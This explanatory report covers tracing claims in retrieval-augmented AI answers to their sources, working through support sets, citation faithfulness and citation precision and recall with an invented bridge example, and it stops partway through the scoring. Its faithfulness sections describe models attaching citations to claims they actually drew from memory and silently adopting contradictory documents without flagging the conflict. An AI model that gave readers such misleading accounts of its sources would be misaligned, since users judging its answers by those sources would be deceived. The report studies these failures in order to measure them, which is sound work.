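# Tracing AI-Generated Claims to Their Sources: Support Sets, Knockout Tests and Citation Accuracy

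## What it means to trace a claim to its source

Source tracing is the practice of linking each statement in a large language model's answer to its source text. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Many products built on these models, from search assistants to tools for lawyers and doctors, fetch documents and have the model answer from them, with numbered citations after sentences or phrases. Readers usually take a citation to mean both that the document supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the document, but either can be true without the other.

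Research on this subject is new, and researchers have not agreed on its terms. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers, 96 of them from 2024. Of the 134, 75% described the task as citing, 62% as attributing and 13% as quoting, with some using more than one term.

In this report, the context is all the text a model receives when it answers, including any fetched documents. A passage is any part of the context that could serve as a source, whether a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that a reader can check by itself. It is often a clause, since one sentence may state several facts that rest on different documents.

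### Where a claim can come from

Answering from fetched documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with a two-part system. The retriever held an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words, with a list of numbers representing each piece. It converted the question into a similar list and picked the few pieces whose lists matched best. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then read the question with the retrieved text and wrote the answer. Today's systems use far larger models and usually place several passages in the context at once, but they still retrieve text first and then write the answer from it.

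Lewis and colleagues called the index the system's non-parametric memory and the generator's parameters its parametric memory. Researchers still use "parametric memory" for what a model learned in training and can state without being given a passage.

A model can still draw on this memory when it retrieves documents. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions from real users, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A program that could only copy phrases from documents would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may still have depended on the documents, because a document can contain clues to an answer without stating it word for word.

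A single phrase can also come partly from a passage and partly from parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway and tracked how much weight each retrieved document had at each step. A document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the weight as the system wrote "Sun", but the weight then spread out over the other documents. The generator also completed the title when given only the opening words "The Sun" and no documents. So the system seems to have used a passage to choose the novel and memory to complete its title.

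Models also produce fluent statements that match no passage and no fact in their training data, which researchers call hallucinations. The parameters produce these statements, as they produce every word, but nothing the model learned or was given supports them.

Tracing a claim is harder when the model's memory and the passage disagree. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with documents that contradicted facts the models stated correctly without any documents. In multiple-choice tests, most responses adopted the document's answer on every question set except one, whose documents made blatantly false claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, so a user reading the rest would have had no sign of it.

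Even when a model has a fact in memory, it may take a claim about that fact from a retrieved passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, altered a number or date in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. For 220 claims, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

### Support, influence and citation

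A passage supports a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a nontechnical test, which is whether an ordinary reader would affirm the claim with "According to" and the passage placed in front of it. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it never mentions his age, because the reader can do the subtraction.

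The "must" in the definition allows some leeway. Readers differ in background knowledge, and Rashkin and colleagues require only that the reader affirm the sentence with some chosen level of confidence. Their test also doesn't measure whether the claim is true, so a passage with a wrong date fully supports a claim that repeats it. Judging the quality of the source is a separate task.

Influence is how much a passage changed the model's output, whether or not the passage supports the claim. If the model would have been just as likely to write the same sentence without the passage, the passage had little influence on it. Influence can't be judged from the text alone, as support can, because it depends on a run that didn't take place.

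Plain RAG does not produce the citations that readers see, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, so developers have to add them. Some have the model write citations as it answers. Others let the model finish and then search for documents that match what it wrote. Documents found this way cannot have influenced the answer, because they were fetched after it was complete.

*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether it cites the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. Its citation score compares document titles with a list prepared in advance, which is a looser standard than checking whether the sources support each claim.

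### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "attribution". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research communities had been using it for unrelated work. People who study language processing meant finding a source that supports an output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People who study training data meant finding the training examples that led a model to produce an output, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

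They define a corroborative evaluator as one that takes a claim and a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates the claim and 0 otherwise. Corroboration may mean a word-for-word match, a paraphrase or logical entailment. A contributive evaluator returns a score between 0 and 1 for how important the source was to one particular model, compared with a model trained without that source. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. One version of the contributive test counts a training document as a contributor if the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim in other units.

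Corroboration therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence. If a second model wrote the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it, but contribution has to be worked out separately for each model.

Worledge and colleagues defined contribution over training data, where a strict test requires retraining the model. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to passages in the context, which a researcher can delete before running the model again. They argue for this using cases where a model misreads a passage and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because no passage contains what the model wrote. A contributive method, which searches for passages that influenced the output, should find the one the model misread. If a claim comes from training alone, the method should trace it to no passage.

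### How a correct citation can be unfaithful

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) consider a deliberately easy question, "What is the capital of Germany?" The retriever returns document 1, which gives the capital as Berlin, and document 2, which praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers that Berlin is the capital, a fact also stored in its parametric memory.

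If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1, there is no problem. If the model answers from memory and then cites document 1 because it agrees, the reader sees the same answer and citation, but the document played no part in producing the answer. If the model cites document 2 only because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is wrong by any standard.

Citation correctness means that the cited passages support the claim. Citation faithfulness, as Wallat and colleagues define it, also requires that the cited document was in the context and causally affected the claim. A citation can therefore be correct without being faithful. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model attaches a citation to a claim that it produced without relying on the cited passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes the model as first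 writing an answer it already has, then searching the passages for one that fits.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, apply the distinction to a question about drug interactions, where a model might recall the answer from training and attach a document that happens to confirm it. They separate asking whether a source could support a claim from asking whether it caused the claim, and in one model with eight billion parameters they found signs that the choice to cite can run in parallel to the work of answering. In their view only an inspection of the model's internals can establish faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues take the other side and rely on changing the passages and watching the output, a method by which they traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims to memory in six small open models. The two camps can at least agree that one finished answer, read by itself, does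 not settle the matter.

A cited passage can be good evidence for a claim even if the model did not use it. Document 1 is just as good a reason to believe that Berlin is the capital either way, and a reader who opens it can check the claim in full. Abbas and colleagues hold that a passage lacks confirmatory power when it agrees with a claim it did not produce, which is too strong as stated. The worry has more force when the model picked the passage because it agreed with the claim. For example, four retrieved documents might contradict an answer the model remembered, while a fifth repeats it. A citation to the fifth would pass a check for support but hide the disagreement.

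It also matters to readers who never open the document. Wallat and colleagues want people to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which works only if the answer came from those sources.

### Who needs support and who needs influence

A reader checking a claim needs a source that supports it, and one good source is usually enough. The reader doesn't need to know which passage influenced the model. Worledge and colleagues include question answering and fact checking among the uses that need this kind of support, and note that neither needs a complete list of sources.

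A developer looking for the cause of an error needs to know what influenced the answer. If an assistant gives a patient the wrong dose, there may be no passage that supports the wrong figure, so the developer looks for the passage whose removal or correction would have changed the answer. Paying authors whose work shaped an output also requires tracing influence, but over training data. An incomplete list is a failure in that case because some authors go unpaid.

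Some people need to trace both influence and support. Worledge and colleagues imagine a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants to know whether the draft borrows from contracts written for another state, which is a question about influence, and whether its terms comply with local law, which is a question about support. The sources that answer the legal question may not have influenced the draft at all. An auditor of a public product has to start from the citations, because users see those, and test them for support, influence or both.

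### The Harlow Bridge example

The following case is invented, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a user asks a model about the history of the Harlow Bridge and the retriever returns four passages:

- **P1:** "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931."
- **P2:** "The Harlow Bridge, open since 1931, was closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck."
- **P3:** "In 2021 the council approved £4 million to repair the Harlow Bridge."
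- **P4:** "The Marlow Bridge was closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck."

The model answers:

> "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 [1] and closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck [4], and two years later the council approved £4 million for repairs [3], which were finished in 2023."

Each number in brackets is the model's citation of the passage with that number. The answer is a single sentence, but it contains four claims:

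- **c1:** The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931.
- **c2:** The Harlow Bridge closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck.
- **c3:** Two years later the council approved £4 million for repairs.
- **c4:** The repairs were finished in 2023.

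## Splitting answers into claims and recording their support sets

A provenance record is stored with an answer and links one claim to the passages that support it, influenced it or are cited for it. To build one, a person or program has to decide where the claim begins and ends, reword it so that it makes sense alone, work out which citations belong to it, and find the groups of passages that support it. A mistake at any step carries through to the later ones.

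### Sentences, clauses and atomic facts

The sentence is the easiest unit to use because software can find sentence boundaries reliably, but one sentence often holds several claims. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer questions about veterinary medicine. They split 1,200 segments of the answers, most about a sentence long, into 4,986 claims, or roughly four per segment.

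In the Harlow Bridge answer, the retrieved passages support three of the four claims but not the completion date of the repairs, so any single verdict on the whole sentence will be wrong about part of it. Checkers can also be too lenient with long statements. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that a model tended to accept a multi-part statement when the evidence covered only some of its parts.

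Many researchers therefore split answers into atomic facts, meaning statements too small to divide further, but almost any statement can be divided further. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, then divide those claims until they reach "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim because earlier studies had not found that finer splitting consistently improves fact-checking.

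Splitting too far can also lose information. If c2 is split into "The Harlow Bridge closed in 2019" and "Cracks were found in the deck of the Harlow Bridge", the order of events expressed by "after" is lost. Both claims could be true even if the cracks were found a year after the closure.

For source tracing, it is sensible to stop splitting a claim when further splits would no longer change which passages the record lists. By that rule, c2 can stay whole because P2 supports every part of it. Claim c3 is a closer call, because P3 alone supports the £4 million and only the timing also needs P2. The record here keeps c3 whole, so it doesn't show that difference.

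Some sentences contain nothing to check. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators labelled sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot and found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in the final sample. Their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.72 after they practised and discussed their differences.

### Making a claim stand alone

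A clause taken out of its sentence often loses its subject and must be rewritten before anyone can check it. For example, "which were finished in 2023" becomes "the repairs to the Harlow Bridge were finished in 2023". Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization.

Without this rewriting, a checker can accept the wrong source. In the answer, c2 reads "closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck", and P4 uses exactly those words about the Marlow Bridge. A checker given only that clause has no reason to reject P4. Once the rewritten claim names the Harlow Bridge, the checker can see that P4 is about a different bridge.

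Deciding how much context a claim needs is harder. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, on which John Smith's support for government regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker would mark it false if a search found Smith opposing regulation of healthcare. By contrast, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete because it doesn't name the court, but only one court fits.

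They therefore test whether missing context changes the result. A language model writes a second, longer version of the claim, adding as much context as it can. A search gathers evidence for each version separately, and a checker judges both. The short version fails if the two verdicts differ, or if both versions pass but the evidence for the short one does not support the long one. For example, suppose the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An article about a building architect called John Miller would support the short claim "Miller has been described as an architect". The verdict might satisfy a fact-checker, but someone tracing the claim's source would have the wrong document.

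Rewriting can also change what evidence a claim needs. One version of c3 is "Two years after the Harlow Bridge closed, the council approved £4 million to repair it", which needs both P2 and P3. Another is "In 2021 the council approved £4 million to repair the Harlow Bridge", which needs only P3, because the rewriter has already added two years to the answer's closure date. If the answer had misdated the closure to 2018, the second version would begin "In 2020", and the record would contain a wrong approval date that the answer never gave.

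A rewriter may even correct the model's mistakes without anyone noticing. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by having the extractor copy claims word for word, but a copied claim may contain a "which" or an "its" that refers to something outside the claim. The simplest remedy is to store both the copied claim, to show what the model wrote, and a reworded claim, to check. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, does something similar with claims taken from source documents, storing the reworded claim and the supporting quotation in separate fields so that a bad rewrite cannot corrupt the quotation.

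Some sentences are too ambiguous to rewrite safely as separate claims. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. Metropolitansky and Larson's claim extractor, Claimify, discards a sentence like this unless the surrounding text makes its meaning clear. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but a provenance record would then be missing part of the answer, so it would be better to keep the sentence and mark it as unresolved.

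### How often automatic extraction fails

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier extractors, DnD, SAFE and VeriScore. All four ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The table shows the share of claims that follow from the answer, the share of checkable details that the claims capture, the share of uncheckable details (such as "iconic") that they leave out, and the share of claims that pass the context test with Google Search.

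| Extractor | Follows from the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims were nearly always faithful to the answer, but they left out 44% of the checkable details, so later checks would miss any false statement among those. DnD left out far less, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer, so a record built on them would include things the model never wrote. For all four methods, about one claim in five was missing context. A language model did most of this grading. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves, and in five cases they disagreed with its verdict on whether the claim followed from the answer.

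Later results vary widely. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand and found one factual error, 13 claims that could not stand alone and three omissions. Guan had a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract claims from news articles and copy out a quotation as evidence for each. Only 90% of the claims followed from their own quotation, and 12% had a decontextualization error, such as the wrong person, time or place. Part of the gap comes from Guan's stricter test, because a whole article can support a claim that one quoted sentence does not. News stories drawn from several outlets may also give the model more chances to pick the wrong name or date when it rewrites a claim.

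### Which words a citation covers

A citation marker doesn't show how much of the preceding text it covers, so an evaluator has to choose a rule.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the sentence as their unit for a claim. They asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions and told them to cite treatment guidelines after each claim. Their program removes the citation markers, records their positions, splits the remaining text into sentences and keeps those that contain a clinical claim. Each marker then covers up to *k* claim sentences before it, stopping at the previous marker. For their main results they set *k* to 1.

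The choice of *k* matters a great deal for some models. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, so raising *k* from 1 to 3 increased the share of its claim sentences with a citation from 49.6% to 83.5%, even though the answers were the same. Claude Opus 5 puts its citations close to its claims, and its share rose only from 98.0% to 98.3%.

Kartáč and colleagues instead treat a citation as covering all the text since the previous citation or blank line, whether that is half a sentence or several sentences. In the Harlow Bridge answer, this rule assigns P1 to c1, P4 to c2 and P3 to c3, and leaves c4 without a citation. A sentence-level rule would apply all three citations to the whole answer, so c4 would appear to have a source.

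The finer rule can also fail. A careful writer would cite P2 for the closure in c2 but might not cite it again for "two years later" in c3. A human reader would carry the date forward, but a program using this rule would report a missing citation. No rule recovers the writer's intent in every case, so the record should store each marker's position and the rule that linked it to the claim.

### Support sets

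Once the claim is fixed, we look for the passages that support it. As with a single passage, a group of passages *S* supports the claim if a reader who accepts all of them must accept the claim. *S* is a minimal support set if it supports the claim but would stop doing so if any one passage were removed. A claim may have several minimal support sets, each of which is enough on its own.

For the Harlow Bridge answer:

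- **c1** has two minimal sets, {P1} and {P2}, because each passage gives the opening year.
- **c2** has one, {P2}. P4 describes another bridge.
- **c3** has one, {P2, P3}. P3 gives the year of the approval and the sum, but "two years later" also depends on the closing date in P2.
- **c4** has none.

The pair {P1, P2} also supports c1, but it is not minimal because either passage alone is enough. Listing such groups is unnecessary because any group that contains a minimal set also supports the claim.

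An empty list, as for c4, means that no group of passages supports the claim. This differs from a list that contains the empty set, which would mean that the claim needs no passages, as with "A bridge that opened in 1931 opened before 1940."

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) measured how often claims need several pieces of evidence together. The dataset contains 185,445 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and other people checked against it. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Checking it requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives that county's population rank. Of all the claims, 16.82% needed several sentences together, and 12.15% needed sentences from more than one page.

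These figures are probably low for ordinary answers, because FEVER's writers had to limit each claim to a single fact. *MiniVer-V* (2026) found that only 16.4% of 195 claims about short videos needed just one piece of evidence, and the median was three. Such counts also depend on how finely someone divides the sources.

People are much better at finding one support set than at finding all of them. Thorne and colleagues compared their annotators' choices with those of experts who searched Wikipedia without a time limit. The experts agreed with 95.42% of the sentences the annotators chose, but the annotators found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert listed 34 sentences, many of them entries in his list of films. FEVER therefore requires a system to find only one complete set when several exist.

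A recorded support set can leave out evidence that a claim needs. FEVER's annotators could use a page's title to work out whom a sentence was about, but the dataset did not record when they did. If P3 had read "In 2021 the council approved £4 million to repair it", a reader would need the page's title to know what "it" meant, so the title would belong in the support set for c3.

### Searching for minimal sets

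A computer could test every group of passages, but the number of groups grows fast. With *n* passages there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, which is 15 for four passages and more than a billion for thirty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the number of passages grows.

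They shorten the search by building sets from the bottom up. A language model first labels each passage as giving full, partial or no support by itself. A passage that gives full support is already a minimal set, and one that gives none can't belong to a minimal set. The program then combines the passages that give partial support into pairs, then threes, and tests each combination. For c3, P1 and P4 give no support, while P2 and P3 each give partial support. The program tests {P2, P3}, finds full support and stops after five tests instead of 15.

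The program stops at the first set size that supports the claim, so it finds the smallest support sets but can miss larger minimal ones. Suppose the context also held two passages that together supported c2, one with the year of the closure and one with the reason. Neither would be enough alone, so the two would form a second minimal set. The program would stop at size one, where it finds {P2}, and never test the pair.

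With Google's PaLM 2, the method's top choice exactly matched a set annotators chose for 64.0% of its predictions on claims from Wikipedia and 59.1% on biomedical claims. Asking the model directly for a minimal set gave 45.6% and 24.3%. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, these figures measure agreement with annotators, who rarely list every valid set and often add a passage for context. Some apparent errors may be correct alternatives that no annotator wrote down.

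### Why, where and how in databases

Database researchers worked on the same problem long before language models. *Why and Where* (2001), by Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan, explains a row in a query result by its why-provenance, which consists of groups of input rows that are each enough to produce it. Each group is called a witness, and a witness is minimal if removing any of its rows means it no longer produces the result. {P1} and {P2} correspond to minimal witnesses for c1.

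Where-provenance is the place in the input from which the query copied a value. In the Harlow Bridge answer, the where-provenance of "£4 million" would be a few characters of P3. "Two years" has no where-provenance, because it appears in no passage and comes from subtracting 2019 from 2021. A search for matching words would find no source for it, although {P2, P3} supports it fully.

Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), added how-provenance, which records the way the inputs combine. It writes alternatives as a sum and joint requirements as a product:

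- c1 = P1 + P2
- c2 = P2
- c3 = P2 × P3
- c4 = 0

The notation can show which claims lose support when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose the publisher withdraws P2. Setting P2 to 0 and the other passages to 1 gives c1 = 1 + 0 = 1, so c1 still has support. However, c2 = 0 and c3 = 0 × 1 = 0, so c2 and c3 lose their support.

The comparison with databases has limits, though *ProvenAI* and other work on language models draw on it. A database query is an exact set of instructions, so software can compute the provenance of its result without error. A model's answer has no such query, so someone has to judge which passages support each claim, and any misjudgement carries into the sums and products. Unlike database provenance, support sets also describe what would justify a claim rather than how it was produced.

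### Types of link

Two passages can both support a claim and still call for different kinds of checking. A reader can confirm a quotation at a glance but has to think through an inference. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, built a test of whether models can identify the type of link as well as the source. They use four types:

- **Quotation:** the sentence copies all or part of the source.
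- **Compression:** it paraphrases or summarises the source.
- **Inference:** it follows from the source by reasoning.
- **Others:** this includes negation and contradiction.

In the Harlow Bridge answer, c1 quotes P1 and compresses P2, which has "open since 1931". c3 is an inference from P2 and P3.

The test covers 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences from existing collections of summaries and answers. For each sentence, three search methods proposed possible sources, and GPT-4o chose among them and labelled the type of each link. Eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours correcting its work and adding sources it had missed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 on the sources and from 0.49 to 0.62 on the link types, depending on the language and the number of documents, which suggests that choosing a link's type is partly a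 matter of opinion.

The best of the eleven models that Zhu and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only 51 out of 100 overall, a score that combines accuracy and completeness for both sources and types. It reached 51 when a search first narrowed down the possible sources, and scored under 10 without the search. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

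GPT-4o often mistook inference for compression. Given the search results, it labelled 299 of 672 inference links correctly and 311 as compression. If it made the same mistake with c3, a reader expecting a summary would look for "two years" in P2 and P3, find it in neither, and might conclude that the claim was false.

TROVE is of little use for studying contradiction. Only 28 links in that analysis fell under "others", and Zhu and colleagues note that the texts contain no hallucinations because the texts did not come directly from language models. TROVE also lists the source sentences for each target sentence without recording whether any one of them is enough or all are needed.

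Guan's system uses a separate type of link to connect contradictory claims from different sources. In one set of articles about a drug recall, the manufacturer blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while investigators traced it to the manufacturer's plant. The system stores both claims with their sources and marks the conflict. On 245 news stories, its summaries gave both sides of 61% of the known conflicts, compared with 18% for a language model that wrote its summary directly.

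An answer's record also needs links like these. If a fifth passage dated the Harlow Bridge's closure to 2018, {P2} would still be a support set for c2, so the record would need a separate contradiction link to show the reader that the sources disagree.

### A record for one claim

Guan has released about 320,000 records of claims from 15,742 news documents. Each record contains the reworded claim, a document number, the start and end of the supporting text, and a number shared by equivalent claims from other documents. Language models often miscount characters, so Guan's system has the model copy out a quotation, then uses ordinary software to find its position in the document. The software located 97% of quotations, though about 4% of the matches pointed to a different occurrence of the same words.

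Guan left the quotations out of the release to avoid republishing news articles. A script restores them from the user's own copy of the documents. This works only if the user's copy is identical to Guan's, because one deleted comma shifts every later position by a character. A record therefore has to identify the version of each source.

Below is an invented record for c3. Character positions start at zero, and the end position is that of the first character after the text.

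| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Words in the answer | "two years later the council approved £4 million for repairs", characters 101 to 160 |
| Reworded claim | Two years after the Harlow Bridge closed, the council approved £4 million to repair it. |
| Source text | P2, copy saved on 1 December 2026, characters 0 to 54; P3, copy saved on 1 December 2026, characters 0 to 67 |
| Minimal support sets | {P2, P3} |
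| Link type | Inference from P2 and P3 together |
| Influence score | Not yet measured |
| Citation | P3, covering the text since the previous citation |
| Support checker | A language model (name and version), then a human reader |
| Date of check | 2 December 2026 |

The support set and the citation have separate fields, which makes it easy to see that the citation is incomplete. The influence score stays empty until someone removes passages and measures the change in the output, because a zero would mean that a test had found no influence. The checker and the date matter because another checker, or a later version of the same one, may reach a different verdict. Some models learn to write parts of such a record along with the answer, but the rest takes separate work.

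Exact source positions help readers check claims faster. In Guan's study, three annotators took an average of 31 seconds to check a claim against a cited passage, 14 seconds when another system cited exact stretches of text, and 9 seconds with Guan's records. Guan's system guarantees that every sentence in its summaries points to some place in a source, but Guan notes that the text there may not support the sentence.

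### Following a claim back through its sources

The record for c3 ends at P2 and P3 and doesn't show where those passages came from. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for recording such histories. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing such as a document or a dataset, an activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. In PROV's terms, the Harlow Bridge answer is an entity, and the model run that generated it is an activity that used P1 to P4.

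PROV also has a relation for an entity that derives from another, with special forms for quotations, revisions and primary sources. If P2 came from a newspaper article that drew on an engineer's report, two of these relations would record the chain. PROV describes how something came about but has no built-in relation for logical support, so anyone who wants to record whether the engineer's report supports c2 has to add that judgement separately.

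Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed provenance tracing, in which software would follow a claim back through successive citations towards its origin. This could help show whether two sources are independent. c1 has two minimal support sets, but they don't confirm it independently if P1 and P2 both took the opening year from the same local history, H. Replacing each passage with H turns P1 + P2 into H + H, or 2H, which means two routes to one origin, so if H has the wrong year, both passages are wrong.

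A claim can also change as it passes from one source to the next. P1 might have changed the local history's "about 1931" to "in 1931", in which case P1 would fully support c1 but the local history would not. A tracer therefore has to check whether each source supports the claim in the answer, as well as the version on the previous page. If a page gives no source or its link is dead, the record should show that the chain stopped there, so that nobody mistakes the last page found for the origin.

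## Measuring citation precision and coverage

A record like the one for c3 describes a single claim. To compare two systems, an evaluator has to summarize thousands of such records in a few numbers. The most common are citation recall and citation precision, whose current definitions come from two 2023 papers.

### The original formulas

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked people to grade search engines that write their own answers. The annotators first set aside statements that needed no source, such as questions to the user. They kept every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that seems obvious to one reader may be new to another. They then judged whether the cited pages, taken together, fully supported each statement.

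- **Citation recall** = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need a source

For precision, the annotators judged whether each citation gave its statement full support, partial support or none.

- **Citation precision** = (T_fs + T_ps) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statements. T_ps is the number that give partial support, counted only when a statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both citations count, so combining sources doesn't lower the precision score.

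Liu and colleagues also combined the two scores into one, citation F1, which stays low if either score is low:

- **Citation F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the grading in a benchmark called ALCE. Its support checker, φ, returns 1 if a text supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't. A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ returns 1 for all its cited passages joined together. An answer's recall is the average over its statements.

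The checker could not recognise partial support, so ALCE needed another rule for precision. It treats a citation as irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- The cited passage does not support the statement by itself.
- The statement's other citations still support it when the checker leaves this one out.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average score over all citations.

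A citation must count as precise only if its statement has a recall of 1. In the Harlow Bridge answer, c2 cites only P4, which describes another bridge. P4 meets the first condition for irrelevance but not the second, because no other citation supports c2. Without the recall requirement, the citation would count as precise. Mody (2026) found a related mistake in the scoring code for *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The code gave credit to citations that passed the check alone even when the cited passages failed it together. Fixing this lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.51 on one set of questions. Logically, adding a passage can't remove support, but a checker's verdict may change with more text.

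ALCE's rule allows redundant citations. If c1 cited both P1 and P2, neither would count as irrelevant, because each supports c1 on its own. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow redundancy because writers often cite extra sources for important claims, such as medical advice.

However, the rule can penalise a useful citation that gives only partial support. If the answer left out c4 and a checker scored the whole sentence against P1, P2 and P3, ALCE would mark P1 as irrelevant, because P1 supports only the opening year, which P2 also gives. Liu and colleagues' rule would count P1, because no single passage supports the whole sentence.

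### Coverage and its several meanings

Citation coverage is simpler:

- **Citation coverage** = claims with at least one citation ÷ claims that need a source

Coverage ignores whether the citations are right, so it can be far higher than recall. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claim sentences, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%, or 97.7% counting partial support. The researchers then searched the guideline sections the model had read and found better quotations for many of the remaining claims. This raised full support to 85.1%, which shows that in most cases the model had the evidence but quoted too little of it.

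Other authors use "coverage" for different quantities. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test for systems that write research reports, uses it for a form of recall. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, measure coverage by comparing the citations with a list prepared in advance. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, measure it by comparing the answer's content with a set of reference claims, whether or not the answer cites anything.

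The table applies each definition to the Harlow Bridge answer, claim by claim. We assume that the reference contains c1, c2 and c3 and cites P1, P2 and P3.

| Source | Term | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Citation coverage | Claims with a citation | 3/4 |
| *DeepScholar-Bench* | Claim coverage | Claims fully supported by citations | 1/4 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Coverage | Reference citations that appear in the answer | 2/3 |
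| Martin and colleagues | Information coverage | Reference claims that appear in the answer | 3/3 |

The meaning of "precision" also varies between papers. Martin and colleagues use "citation precision" for the share of claims that their cited documents support, which Liu and colleagues would call recall. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

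### Scoring the Harlow Bridge answer

The table shows the original citations and a corrected set.

| Claim | Original citations | Full support? | Corrected citations | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: opened in 1931 | [1] | Yes | [1] | Yes |
| c2: closed in 2019 after cracks were found | [4] | No | [2] | Yes |
| c3: £4 million approved two years later | [3] | No, only partial | [2][3] | Yes |
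| c4: repairs finished in 2023 | None | No | None | No |

In the original answer, three of the four claims have a citation, so coverage is 3/4. Only c1 has full support, so recall is 1/4.

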